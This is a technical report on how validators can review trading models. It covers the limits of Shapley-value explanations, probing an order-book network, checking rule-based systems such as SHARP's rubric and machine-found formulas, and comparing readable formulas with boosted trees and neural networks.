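Momentum's share of the gap ranges from 5% to 64%, and in one row it exceeds volatility's. A validation report that gives Shapley values without naming the method is therefore hard to interpret. The software's description may not reliably identify the method either. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that KernelSHAP, a popular general-purpose algorithm, is meant to estimate conditional averages but assumes independence, so in effect it averages independently. None of the numbers in the table measures how much the prediction would change if someone removed momentum from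 the tree.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Many trading inputs are closely related. The seven-input stock-ranking model, for instance, has three measures of past return and two of volatility. If two such inputs are about equally useful, the first tree may split on one rather than the other by chance. Later trees fit the remaining errors, so the input used first tends to be assigned most of the importance the two share. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse their ranking.

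Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated and equally important, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. One model may rely more on the first of two such inputs, while an equally good model relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must therefore change between the models, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this conflict is to declare the two inputs tied, which gives up completeness.

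In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with inputs correlated at 0.9, the order of importance of two related inputs flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. On a medical dataset, 41% of pairs of inputs were unstable when ranked by Shapley values and 91% when ranked by permutation importance. Correlation alone does not cause unstable rankings. Loan data from Lending Club included a pair with a correlation of 0.86 but had no unstable pairs, because the inputs differed clearly in importance.

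One recommendation is to average the Shapley values of at least 25 retrained models and to report inputs as interchangeable if their importance is still too close to rank. In simulations, averaging was enough to bring the rate at which two inputs swapped ranks below 1%. In medical data, the least stable pair still swapped about 30% of the time with 25 models.

An importance ranking that accurately describes the model a validator approves can be out of date after next month's retraining. A firm that retrains often would do better to record the combined importance of all its momentum inputs, which should change less than the ranking of the individual inputs within that group. Changing only the random seed is a poor test of whether a ranking is stable if the software uses all the data for every tree. Caraker and colleagues found that one boosting program produced identical models every time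 under that setting, but that the instability returned when they varied the training data.

### Surrogates, constraints and stress inputs

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. The simplest surrogate for the example tree would have a single split. The best single split is on volatility, predicting +50 if it is low and +4 if it is high, which accounts for 66% of the variance in the tree's predictions. But the surrogate predicts +4 for stocks with high momentum and high volatility, while the tree predicts −20. Someone who approved the tree based on this surrogate would not know that the tree sells these stocks short. A reviewer should therefore check where a surrogate disagrees with the model as well as how often.

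Surrogates can work well when the underlying pattern is simple. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) trained a neural network to predict the next price change and trade from recent ones. Shapley values showed that the most recent trades mattered most. Recent buying raised the predictions, but the effect levelled off for large trades. The network predicted that prices would move in the direction of the last trade if that trade had left the price unchanged, and it predicted a weaker effect or a reversal if the trade had moved the price.

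Naviglio and Lillo wrote these patterns as a short formula, which performed about as well as the network. They also confirmed that averages computed directly from the market data showed similar patterns. A firm in this position could trade on the formula instead of the network, which would give its validator a readable model to review.

By contrast, developers apply monotonic constraints during training. A constraint might require that the prediction never fall when momentum rises and all other inputs stay the same. The example tree breaks this rule because high momentum lowers the prediction from +10 to −20 when volatility is high. Refitting the same tree by least squares under the constraint would set both of those leaves to +5 and keep the +60 leaf unchanged.

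Of these tools, only a constraint guarantees something about every possible input, which makes it valuable to a reviewer. But it fixes only the direction of an effect, not its size. The guarantee also assumes that the other inputs stay the same, whereas a jump in a stock's price changes its one-month return, twelve-month return and volatility together. And if stocks with high momentum and high volatility do tend to fall, the constraint has removed a correct prediction.

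The most direct method is to use stress inputs, where the reviewer enters a situation of interest and sees what the model predicts. For the stock with high momentum and low volatility, switching momentum to low reduces the prediction by 50 basis points, and switching volatility to high reduces it by 80. The reviewer could not have worked this out from momentum's Shapley value of 9.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Shapley values and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the behaviour of models from moderately rich classes, including neural networks. They add that once a reviewer has defined the question precisely, running the model many times can work better than many complex attribution methods.

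Stress inputs can also show where a boosted-tree model stops responding to an input. Filom and colleagues note that the output of such a model is constant within regions bounded by its thresholds, so above the highest volatility threshold, the prediction no longer changes with volatility. A risk manager who enters twice the highest volatility on record may get the same score as for an ordinary turbulent week, which would show that the model cannot distinguish a crisis from a bad week. The reviewer has to guess which situations will matter, because testing every combination of 200 inputs at just two values each would take 2²⁰⁰ runs.

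### Transformers trained on order books

These tools are much less informative for a transformer trained on order-book data. The small network described earlier takes 128 events with seven fields each, or 896 inputs per forecast. It makes about half a million forecasts for Apple shares in a trading day, so a full set of Shapley values for one day would contain hundreds of millions of numbers.

The bigger problem is that a single input to the transformer has no fixed meaning. Event 57 might be a large purchase in one forecast and a small cancellation in the next, whereas input 57 in a boosted-tree model might always be the twelve-month return. Individual events are also ambiguous, since a trader may cancel an order because she expects the price to fall or just to move the order by a cent. The useful information is in patterns across many events, such as persistent buying. A reviewer can learn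 more by measuring a recognisable pattern of this kind, varying it in realistic sequences of events, and checking how the forecasts respond.

The sequences should include turbulent days. *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting* (2026) explains that developers choose transformers for order books because these networks can capture patterns over long stretches of events. But it adds that they depend on market conditions staying similar and often adapt badly to sudden changes.

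A transformer mixes each event's list of numbers with those of earlier events in several rounds, and an attention map is a picture that accurately shows how much weight the network gave each event in a particular round. The CFA Institute includes attention maps among the visual explanations available to finance firms, and they seem to offer reviewers a shortcut.

A large weight on an event does not show whether the event pushed the forecast up or down. The event may have had little effect, because the network may hardly use the information it mixed in. After the first round of mixing, each list already contains information from earlier events, so a large weight on event 100 may reflect event 60. Each map in a network of this size contains 8,256 weights (128 × 129 / 2), and every round of mixing has at least one map.

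Retraining may also change the maps. Caraker and colleagues tested a small language model that they had trained five times to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring words they examined, the training runs often disagreed on which word received more attention. They used only ten sentences, and the result may not apply to order books, but a reviewer could run the same test on a trading model.

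### Locating market concepts inside a network

Researchers can look for recognisable concepts in a network's internal numbers instead of asking which inputs matter. In October 2026, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* for a network with 8.2 million parameters that predicts the next order-book message. The network is a state-space model rather than a transformer. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state, and updates it as messages arrive. The researchers trained it on messages for eight large US stocks and never showed it the order book itself.

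They first tested whether the state contained order-flow imbalance, a measure of net buying pressure that helps to explain short-term price moves. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to estimate the imbalance from the numbers in the state. On days not used to fit it, the probe accounted for 59% of the variation in Google's order-flow imbalance over 500 messages. A probe fitted to a network of the same design with random weights accounted for 1%, so the information came from training, not the network's design. A snapshot of the order book accounted for 12%. Probes for traded volume and volatility accounted for about 50% of the variation in each.

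Order-flow imbalance was easiest to read in the third of the network's 13 layers and almost disappeared in the middle layers. Researchers usually probe a transformer's "residual stream", the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, but in this network those probes accounted for no more than 6% of order-flow imbalance, volume or volatility.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Mohl and colleagues changed the network's state and measured the effect on its output. They defined an "order flow" direction as the difference between the average state during heavy buying and the average state during heavy selling. Pushing the state along this direction, from the selling end of its normal range to the buying end, raised the predicted probability that the next message would be a buy from 0.42 to 0.61. A push towards heavy trading raised the probability of an execution from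 0.002 to 0.090, and a push towards turbulence widened the range of predicted prices. Thirty control directions of the same size, built from shuffled labels, did not reproduce these responses.

The results were weaker when the network generated 50 messages after the push and the researchers ran them through a simulated exchange. Traded volume rose and fell as predicted. Order flow responded only to pushes towards selling, and the price stayed within the range of the controls. Pushing towards high volatility did not make prices more volatile. A reviewer who checked only the next-message probabilities would have overestimated how well these directions control the network's behaviour.

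Mohl and colleagues also produced a counterpart to an attention map by writing the network's state as a weighted sum of contributions from past messages. Across all layers, the newest message accounted for 58% of the total, which suggests that the network has a very short memory. But it accounted for only 7% of the order-flow signal in the third layer, where half of the signal came from messages more than about 56 steps back. Most of this discrepancy comes from combining the layers, because the newest message accounted for 10% of the state in the third layer alone. A reviewer who relied on the combined map would have misjudged how the network measures order flow.

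For an overseer, this is the most convincing evidence so far that an order-book network can contain concepts a trader would recognise. But it is not an audit, because the researchers found concepts they had chosen to look for and left the search for unknown ones to future work. The probe also appears to miss most of the variation in rare, extreme bursts of order flow, which are what a risk manager worries about. Its raw accuracy was close to zero for Meta and Microsoft, where such bursts dominate.

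### Are post-hoc explanations enough?

In *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, the finance academic Daniele Bianchi says that free software now does work that once needed a specialist, with most analyses taking minutes and complex ones taking hours. He accepts that each of these tools is imperfect but argues that, together, they can shorten the time it takes to put a model into production. On this view, the choice between an effective model and an explainable one is a "false dilemma".

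The article also reports that hard-to-understand models take longer to approve for live trading, so faster approval matters to firms. But it gives no approval times from before and after firms adopted the tools, and faster approval doesn't show that reviewers caught more problems.

Liang and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because they used explanations to make decisions. They estimated how much each input had contributed to the Sharpe ratio after costs, then gave the better inputs more influence and the worse ones less, without retraining the models. In tests on data from 2006 to 2024, using only information available at the time, the best version raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.62 to 0.76 for boosted trees and from 0.58 to 0.83 for a neural network. Explanations unrelated to the models probably would not have produced these gains.

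However, an explanation can be useful without accurately describing a particular model. The gain for boosted trees came from averaging their attributions with the neural network's, so the adjustment did not rely on an explanation of the trees alone. Individual attributions were also noisy. About 10% of the yearly figures were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

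The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. A central objection is that an explanation only approximates the model and can be wrong about it. Han and colleagues, who share Rudin's preference for interpretability, reply that TreeSHAP's values for boosted trees are exact. This addresses the objection about approximation but doesn't solve the problem in the worked example, where 9 and 13.5 are both exact.

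Other critics worry about how people use explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the charge that they are "fool's gold", rationalisations that keep users from questioning a model. The CFA Institute notes that a provider could choose whichever method gives the most convenient answer. In the worked example, a developer could truthfully report momentum's share as 5% or 64%, depending on the method. A validator can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any results.

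Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, answers the critics by arguing that science often makes progress with simplified accounts. An explanation can provide real knowledge if its users treat it as an approximation and test what follows from it. Naviglio and Lillo did this by checking the network's patterns against market data and then testing the formula. A validator who files a chart of Shapley values without testing its implications does not meet this condition.

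Oh later qualified this defence. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) separates two checks. One compares a model's predictions with what happened, and the other compares an explanation with the model. Even if perfect, neither check, alone or combined with the other, would establish that the model works the way the world does. Suppose a model predicts well and Shapley values correctly show that it relies on turnover. Turnover still may not cause returns, so the relationship could vanish when the market changes. Evidence for a cause has to come from elsewhere, such as economic theory or experiments.

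To approve a model, validators need to know both what it does and whether its design makes sense. Post-hoc tools can help a lot in showing what the model does, especially when the reviewer asks a precise question and runs the model to answer it, but they can only suggest hypotheses about whether the design makes sense. Readable rules have the same limitation, because a rule to buy when turnover is high describes the model clearly but provides no evidence about the market.

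## Reviewing a rule-based trading model before approval

A validator can start reviewing a rule-based model by reading it. How much she learns depends on how the rules combine into a score. Some models apply only one rule to each stock, others add many rules together, and in SHARP a language model determines how the rules are applied.

### Lists, sums and formulas

An ordered rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries from the top. The first rule whose condition holds decides the prediction. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) gives a complete example, which predicts whether a person's salary is high or low:

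1. If capital gains are at least 5,119, predict high.
2. Otherwise, if the person is single, predict low.
3. Otherwise, if the person works in the private sector and has a bachelor's degree, predict high.
4. Otherwise, if the person has a master's degree or a doctorate, predict high.
5. Otherwise, if capital losses are between 1,882 and 1,978, predict high.
6. Otherwise, predict low.

Each rule in an ordered list has an unwritten condition that no earlier rule applied, so a reviewer can't approve a rule in the middle without reading all the rules before it. For example, rule 4 as written predicts a high salary for anyone with a doctorate, but it never applies to single people because rule 2 already covers them.

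*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) reduces a complex trading agent to a single comparison: buy if the quantity at the best bid is larger than the quantity at the best offer, and sell short if it is smaller. This rule is easy to check, but it only approximates the agent, and the paper's simulation did not include trading costs.

In a model with weighted rules, every rule whose condition holds adds its weight to the score. *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) describes the best-known method, RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008. RuleFit fits a set of decision trees, splits them into separate rules, and then gives each rule a weight, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The example tree from the previous section would become

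score = 60 × [high momentum, low volatility] − 20 × [high momentum, high volatility] + 10 × [low momentum],

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. With only one tree, exactly one bracket equals 1. With rules from hundreds of trees, many apply at once.

*Making use of supercomputers in financial machine learning* (Cotte, Lagier and colleagues, 2022) describes AdLearn, a program that finds investment rules. AdLearn sorts each input into five bins, from very small to very large. Each rule's prediction is the average past outcome when its condition held. One rule in a sample of the program's output applies when one input is large or very large and another is small or very small. It predicts −0.054 and covers 11% of the observations.

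An additive model has one curve for each input and adds up the heights of the curves. It may also include terms for pairs of inputs. With momentum and volatility as the inputs, the model is

$$\text{score} = c + m(\text{momentum}) + v(\text{volatility}) + p(\text{momentum}, \text{volatility}),$$

where *c* is a constant, *m* and *v* are the two curves and *p* is the pair term.

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), an engineering paper, gives an example in which the two curves contribute −0.36 and +0.13 and the pair term contributes +0.25, for a total of +0.02 before adding the constant. A reviewer can see that the first input lowered the score and can read from its curve what any other value would have contributed.

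Without the pair term, going from low to high momentum would change every stock's score by the same amount. The example tree needs the pair term because its momentum effect changes sign with volatility. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) therefore allows straight lines, curves and pair terms in a model of stock returns, and uses the data to choose among them. Pair terms may not add much in practice. In *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026), curves of single company characteristics alone achieved most of a larger model's portfolio performance.

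Finally, a formulaic alpha is a short formula, usually over prices and trading volume. Kakushadze (2016), in *101 Formulaic Alphas*, published 101 of them from real trading, written so that they also run as computer code. The average holding period ranges from about 0.6 to 6.4 days. *Feature Selection via the Intervened Interpolative Decomposition* (2022) gives a simple example of the type:

alpha = −(close today − close five days ago) / close five days ago

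The formula is a bet that the last five days' price move will reverse. Nvidia had risen 16.1% in five days when SHARP bought it, so this formula would have given it a score of −0.161, a reason to sell. A reviewer can compute that score by hand, state the idea in one sentence and challenge it.

### SHARP's rubric

Each rule in SHARP's rubric has an identifier, a category, and a condition and action written in ordinary language. The category groups rules by function, such as weighting news or responding to market-wide indicators. Chen and colleagues start every sector with the same six rules and add one to four specific to that sector, such as a rule about drug approvals for biotech companies. Their code limits the rubric to 18 rules. Once the rubric has 12, the language model that proposes changes is instructed to remove a rule for each one it adds.

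The last column of the table shows whether each shared rule changes the predicted return or the confidence, the two numbers that SHARP multiplies to get a score.

| Identifier | Condition | Action | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `temporal_priced_in` | In five trading days, the stock has moved over 3% in the direction of the news | Cut the signal by 70% | Not specified |
| `temporal_earnings_season` | A scheduled earnings report is no more than five trading days away, before or after | Halve the weight of other news | Not specified |
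| `news_analyst_rating` | An analyst has changed a rating or price target | Multiply the weight by 1.3 for a top-tier bank, by 1.0 for others | Not specified |
| `news_generic_market` | The news is general market commentary | Cut its weight by 60% | Not specified |
| `macro_high_vix` | The VIX is above 25 | Cut bullish return estimates by 30% | Predicted return |
| `news_count_low` | There are fewer than three articles on the stock | Cap confidence at 0.4 | Confidence |

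Four of the six rules change a "signal" or a "weight", but neither term appears in the formula for the score, so the language model has to interpret them. If it applies the first rule by cutting the predicted return by 70%, the score also drops by 70%. If it cuts both the return and the confidence by 70%, the score drops by 91%, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Both interpretations fit the wording, so a reviewer can understand every rule in this table and still be unable to work out a stock's score.

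### Checking the rules

For a model in any of these forms, a reviewer can ask:

- why each rule should work
- how often it fires, meaning how often its condition holds
- whether it overlaps with other rules or contradicts them
- where its thresholds come from
- whether its data would have been available in time
- how the resulting score becomes a position

**Rationale.** Developers should be able to explain why a pattern exists and why it might last, but a good explanation is weak evidence. SHARP's first rule is based on the idea that a stock that has already risen on good news has little further to go. When Chen and colleagues optimised the rubric for technology stocks, the rule reversed, so that recent gains counted in a stock's favour. The reversed rule also has a plausible rationale, since AI stocks were rallying in 2025. It is still called `temporal_priced_in`, so a reviewer who skimmed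 the rule names would think it did the opposite of what it does.

In *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of programs that search for trading formulas, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn of "narrative overfitting", in which a language model writes a convincing explanation for a chance correlation. They recommend testing a hypothesis independently of how appealing it sounds. They also want developers to disclose how many candidates a search evaluated and to report on those it rejected.

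AdLearn shows why the number of candidate rules matters. With 1,238 inputs and up to two conditions per rule, about 150 million rules were possible. The program discarded weak one-condition rules before combining the rest, so it would have tested at most about 44,000, based on the figures Cotte and colleagues report. Of these, 5,802 met its criteria, and it kept 21. Cotte and colleagues reasonably consider 21 rules few enough to interpret. But a validator who saw only those 21 would not know how many rules the program had tested, and so could not judge how likely it was that some fit the data by luck.

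**Firing rate.** A rule that almost never fires has almost no track record. AdLearn requires each rule to fire on more than 5% of its nearly two million observations, or about 99,000. *ESG investments* (2020), which derives stock-picking rules from companies' environmental, social and governance data, also sets a minimum firing rate. SHARP sets no minimum, and Chen and colleagues do not publish firing rates.

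A reviewer can estimate how often some rules will fire. If a stock's daily volatility is 2%, its five-day moves have a standard deviation of about 4.5% (2% × √5), and under a normal distribution it moves more than 3% in a given direction about a quarter of the time. For a stock with a daily volatility of 1%, the figure is about 9%. The priced-in rule would therefore apply its discount routinely to the first stock and only occasionally to the second. If news tends to follow price moves, the rule would fire more often than these estimates suggest.

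The number of observations can overstate the evidence about a market-wide rule. If the VIX is above 25 for ten trading days in a row, the VIX rule fires 160 times across SHARP's 16 stocks, but the reviewer has evidence from only one volatile two-week period.

**Overlaps and contradictions.** Rules that make sense separately may combine badly. For example, three of SHARP's rules apply to upbeat market commentary about a stock that has risen 4% this week and reports earnings tomorrow. They cut the signal by 70%, 50% and 60%. Applying all three in turn leaves 6% of the signal (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4), while applying only the largest cut leaves 30%. Adding them gives a cut of 180%, which would turn a buy signal into a sell signal. The rubric's four fields include neither a priority nor a method for combining rules, so the choice is left to the language model.

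AdLearn limits overlap by accepting a new rule only if enough of the observations it covers are not covered by rules already chosen. It checks this separately for rules that predict gains and rules that predict losses, so a buy rule and a sell rule can still fire on the same stock. A reviewer should find out what happens when they do.

Two formulas can look different and produce almost the same scores, so comparing their text is not enough. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing the formulas' outputs, such as scores, risk exposures and returns. Kakushadze reports an average correlation of 15.9% between pairs of his 101 formulas, which suggests that most of them add something new.

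**Thresholds.** Chen and colleagues took the thresholds in the starting rules from standard financial commentary, so the 3%, the 25 and the 0.4 are conventions, not fitted to data. A threshold's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. SHARP reads either one or three days of news, depending on which worked better for the sector in a validation month. Requiring three articles in one day is much stricter than requiring three in three days, so the low-news rule would fire more often with the shorter window.

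The simplest test is to move each threshold slightly and see how many positions change. *AlphaEval* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating trading formulas, uses a related test that adds random noise to a formula's inputs and measures how well the new ranking of stocks correlates with the old one. Formulas with a correlation of at least 0.9 had significantly smaller maximum drawdowns than the rest, so the test appears to detect a kind of fragility that leads to larger losses.

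**Data timing.** A historical test can accidentally use information that nobody had at the time. SHARP's timetable avoids this problem because the system uses prices up to the day's close and news up to 23:59 UTC, then trades at the next morning's open, at least 13.5 hours after the news cutoff. But the earnings rule depends on when a company will report, and the inputs that Chen and colleagues list (news, price history and market indicators) do not include a calendar of earnings dates. The language model could apply the rule only if an article mentioned the date or if it could estimate the date from the company's usual schedule.

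Formulas often need today's closing price, as the five-day reversal formula does, so nobody can compute them exactly until it is too late to trade at that price. A test that assumes a purchase at today's close therefore assumes an impossible trade. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search*, measure 20-day returns from the same close that their formulas can use as an input. Ding and colleagues do the same by default with one-day returns. The error is probably small over 20 days but could matter a lot over one. Chen and colleagues avoid it by measuring returns from the next open.

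### From score to position

The last check is easy to skip because by then the reviewer has read all the rules and may feel she understands the model. She could miss, for example, that SHARP's VIX rule appears to limit risk but leaves the portfolio unchanged. Chen and colleagues do not report this as a finding, but it follows from their definitions if the language model applies the rule exactly.

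This example uses a small version of SHARP's portfolio, with six stocks instead of 16. The portfolio buys the two stocks with the highest scores and shorts the two with the lowest, all in equal amounts. The table also includes a symmetric VIX rule, which SHARP's optimisation added for consumer companies. The rule makes bullish predictions 30% weaker and bearish ones 30% stronger.

| Stock | Score | After the VIX rule | After the symmetric rule | Position in all three cases |
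|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Buy |
| B | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Buy |
| C | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.63 | None |
| D | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.78 | None |
| E | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 | Short |
| F | −2.8 | −2.8 | −3.64 | Short |

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Confidence is never negative, so a stock with a bullish prediction cannot have a negative score. Multiplying its predicted return by 0.7 multiplies its score by 0.7. The VIX rule therefore replaces each score *s* with

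$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 0.7\,s & \text{if } s > 0 \\ s & \text{if } s \le 0. \end{cases}$$

This function always increases with *s*, so the rule doesn't change how the stocks rank against each other. SHARP's portfolio depends only on that ranking, so the rule doesn't change the portfolio either. The same is true of the symmetric rule, although it sounds even more cautious. The portfolio could change if the language model applied either rule unevenly across stocks, but that would be an error rather than a form of risk control.

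By contrast, suppose a firm takes a $1 million position for each point of score in all six stocks. Before the rule, it owns $6.4 million of stock and is short $4.4 million. After the rule, it owns $4.48 million and is still short $4.4 million, so its net bet on rising prices falls from $2 million to $80,000, as a reader of the rule would expect.

Even then, the effect disappears if the firm rescales each side of the portfolio to a fixed total. Stock A makes up 62.5% of the long side both before the rule (4.0 / 6.4) and after it (2.8 / 4.48). The rule would matter again if the firm set a minimum score for buying. With a minimum of 1.2, stock B would qualify before the rule but not after it.

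The rule about scarce news is different because it can apply to one stock and not another. Suppose stock B has a predicted return of 2.0 and a confidence of 0.75, which give it a score of 1.5, but there are only two articles about the stock. The rule caps the confidence at 0.4, which lowers the score to 0.8. Stock C scores 0.9, so it takes B's place in the portfolio.

This rule can remove a stock from the portfolio, but it can't make a position smaller. For example, if stock A has a predicted return of 5.0 and a confidence of 0.8, its score is 4.0, and the cap reduces that score to 2.0. Stock A still ranks first, and the portfolio holds as much of it as before. A portfolio manager would therefore be wrong to assume that SHARP takes smaller positions in stocks it has little information on.

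A reviewer can find these problems without algebra by taking a few months of recorded scores, applying each rule in ordinary code, and counting how many positions differ with and without it. A rule that never changes a position may be harmless, but the firm shouldn't list it as a risk control.

### Where reading stops working

The most obvious limit on reviewing rules is the length of the list. Eighteen rules form 153 pairs, which a patient reviewer could check, but up to 262,144 combinations of rules could fire together. RuleFit can produce far longer lists. *FIRE* (2023), which proposes an alternative, notes that the number of rules grows exponentially with tree depth. It also notes that sets of shallow trees contain many highly correlated rules, and that RuleFit's penalty is poor at choosing among them. When refitted on slightly different data, RuleFit might therefore keep a different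 rule from a group of near-duplicates, much as retraining boosted trees can change the importance ranking of related inputs.

Jerome Friedman, who helped invent RuleFit, wanted it to be interpretable. In *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (2015), he says a weighted sum is easy to interpret "as long as you can interpret the constituents". Machine-found formulas often have constituents that people can't interpret.

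Yang and colleagues built a program, AlphaCFG, that searches for formulas using a grammar, a set of construction rules that prevents invalid expressions. They publish ten of the formulas it found for large Chinese stocks and describe them as strongly interpretable. One is

log |Std(0.05 − volume, 40)|,

where Std is the standard deviation over the last 40 days. Yang and colleagues explain it as the volatility of inverse trading volume, and hence a measure of how illiquidity varies. But 0.05 − volume is not the inverse of volume. Neither subtracting from a constant nor reversing the sign affects a standard deviation, so the formula is just the logarithm of the standard deviation of volume. It will tend to be highest for heavily traded stocks, which are usually the most liquid.

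The formula with the largest weight among the ten takes the logarithm of the logarithm of the day's lowest price, with a floor of −0.01. For any price above about 2.7, the floor has no effect and the value rises with the price, from 0.83 at a price of 10 to 1.53 at a price of 100. Its weight is negative, so the model favours low-priced shares. A validator would want to question this preference, since a company can halve its share price by splitting each share in two, but the double logarithm makes the preference hard to notice.

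Yang and colleagues limited the length of these formulas, but the double logarithm fits well within the limit. Their grammar also does not check units. One of the classic formulas they used AlphaCFG to improve was the five-day change in a stock's closing price. The new version takes the closing price and subtracts either the 30-day covariance between trading volume and average price or −0.1, whichever is larger. The correlation between the formula's scores and later returns rose from 0.005 to 0.039. However, recording volume in thousands of shares instead of single shares would change the ranking of the stocks, which is hard to reconcile with any economic rationale.

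These are good reasons to ask developers to simplify each formula, state its units and plot its value against each input before review. A machine-written formula may turn out to contain a simple idea, as the double logarithm does, and the reviewer can then judge that idea.

Reading the parts also helps less if an opaque model combines them. *Sentiment-Aware Stock Price Prediction with Transformer and LLM-Generated Formulaic Alpha* (2025) uses readable formulas as inputs to a transformer, and Ding and colleagues mention boosted trees as a common way to combine formulas. A reviewer would know that a high value of the five-day reversal formula means the stock has fallen, but not whether this makes the combined model more likely to buy, which might depend on the other inputs. The validator still needs black-box tools for this kind of model. AlphaCFG's combination of ten formulas is easier to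 review because it is a sum with visible weights.

### Grading a formula's financial logic

Some search programs produce more formulas than people can read. Ding and colleagues give a language model, GPT-4o, a list of formulas and ask it to score each from 50 to 100 for the soundness of its market logic, with a short explanation. They call the average score for a set of formulas its Logic Score.

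One study compared formulas from several search programs with randomly generated ones, using Chinese and US stocks. The random formulas scored 60.0 in China and 63.0 in the US. AlphaGen, a program that learns to build formulas by trial and error, scored lower, at 59.0 and 58.0. AlphaAgent and FAMA, which both use a language model to write formulas, scored highest. AlphaAgent scored 70.0 and 71.5, and FAMA scored 69.0 and 70.0.

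It isn't clear how much of that lead reflects better logic. Ding and colleagues ran AlphaAgent and FAMA on GPT-4o, the same model that did the grading, so it may have given higher scores to formulas like its own. Random formulas also scored at least 10 points above the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room to separate nonsense from weak ideas.

Ding and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ranking of formulas with one by human experts and found strong agreement, both near the top of the list and across the top 100. They acknowledge that the scores can depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

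A high Logic Score also does not mean that a formula is robust. AlphaAgent had the highest Logic Score in both markets but did worst on the noise test, where small disturbances in the data reordered its stocks more than any other program's. Its correlations on that test were 0.415 in China and 0.464 in the US.

A firm with hundreds of candidate formulas could reasonably use such scores to decide which a person should read first. It would need to be more careful with the written explanations, because a language model could easily repeat the mistake about inverse volume, and a reviewer who read only the explanation could not catch it.

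## Weighing readable rules against returns

Trading only models that its staff can read may lower a firm's returns. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare readable formulas with black boxes on the same stocks and dates. But market returns are so noisy that a few years of data often cannot show which of two models is better.

### Measures of performance

The information coefficient (IC) measures how well a model's scores predict returns. For each day, an analyst computes the correlation across stocks between the scores and the returns that followed, then averages these daily correlations over the test period. Rank IC uses the stocks' ranks instead, so a few extreme returns can't dominate it.

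A perfect model would have an IC of 1 and a useless one 0, and respectable stock-picking models have ICs of a few hundredths. If scores and returns follow a normal distribution, the higher-scored of two randomly chosen stocks does better about 51.6% of the time at an IC of 0.05 and about 50.6% of the time at 0.02. Such a small edge can still be worth a lot to a firm that applies it to hundreds of stocks.

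The other common measures describe a portfolio. A portfolio that returns 10% a year with a volatility of 8% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.25. If it grows from $100 to $120 and then falls to $90, its drawdown is 25%. A longer test leaves more time for a large drawdown, so drawdowns are only comparable over the same dates.

Trading costs can reverse a ranking of models. Yu and colleagues use a simple formula:

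net return = gross return − cost rate × turnover,

where turnover is the share of the portfolio that the model replaces. Suppose it costs 0.2% to sell one stock and buy another. A model that replaces 5% of its portfolio each day pays about 2.5% a year, while one that replaces half of it each day pays about 25%.

### Formulas against boosted trees and neural networks

*AlphaPADI* (Jin, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It covers large Chinese companies (the CSI300 index), medium-sized Chinese companies (the CSI500) and large American companies (the S&P 500). Jin and colleagues trained each model on data from 2016–2020 to predict returns over the next 20 trading days, chose settings using data from 2021–2022, and tested the models on data from 2023–2025.

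Jin and colleagues' program, AlphaPADI, searches for a set of 20 or 50 formulas that work well together. A linear model then combines them with fixed weights, so the final score is as easy to inspect as the formulas. The black boxes were XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, and a neural network. Both used Alpha158, a standard library of 158 price and volume inputs. Jin and colleagues also combined the same inputs linearly. The table gives each model's IC, with its rank IC in brackets.

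| Inputs | Combined by | CSI300 | CSI500 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPADI's formulas | Linear model | 0.044 (0.066) | 0.044 (0.076) | 0.052 (0.045) |
| Alpha158 | Linear model | 0.027 (0.025) | 0.011 (0.016) | 0.022 (0.019) |
| Alpha158 | Boosted trees | 0.019 (0.027) | 0.008 (0.025) | 0.012 (0.007) |
| Alpha158 | Neural network | 0.025 (0.036) | 0.009 (0.028) | 0.018 (0.014) |

AlphaPADI leads everywhere, but it differs from the black boxes in its inputs as well as in how it combines them. The three Alpha158 models are a fairer test of what a firm loses by avoiding a black box, because they use the same inputs and differ only in how they combine them. On these inputs, the black boxes had no clear advantage. The linear model had the highest IC in all three markets, although both black boxes had a higher rank IC in China. It also had the highest return after costs, at 7.5%, 11.9%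 and 15.7% a year, against 5.9%, 9.6% and 15.0% for the boosted trees.

Jin and colleagues tuned AlphaPADI for this task but took the settings for XGBoost and the neural network from another project, so a well-tuned black box might do better.

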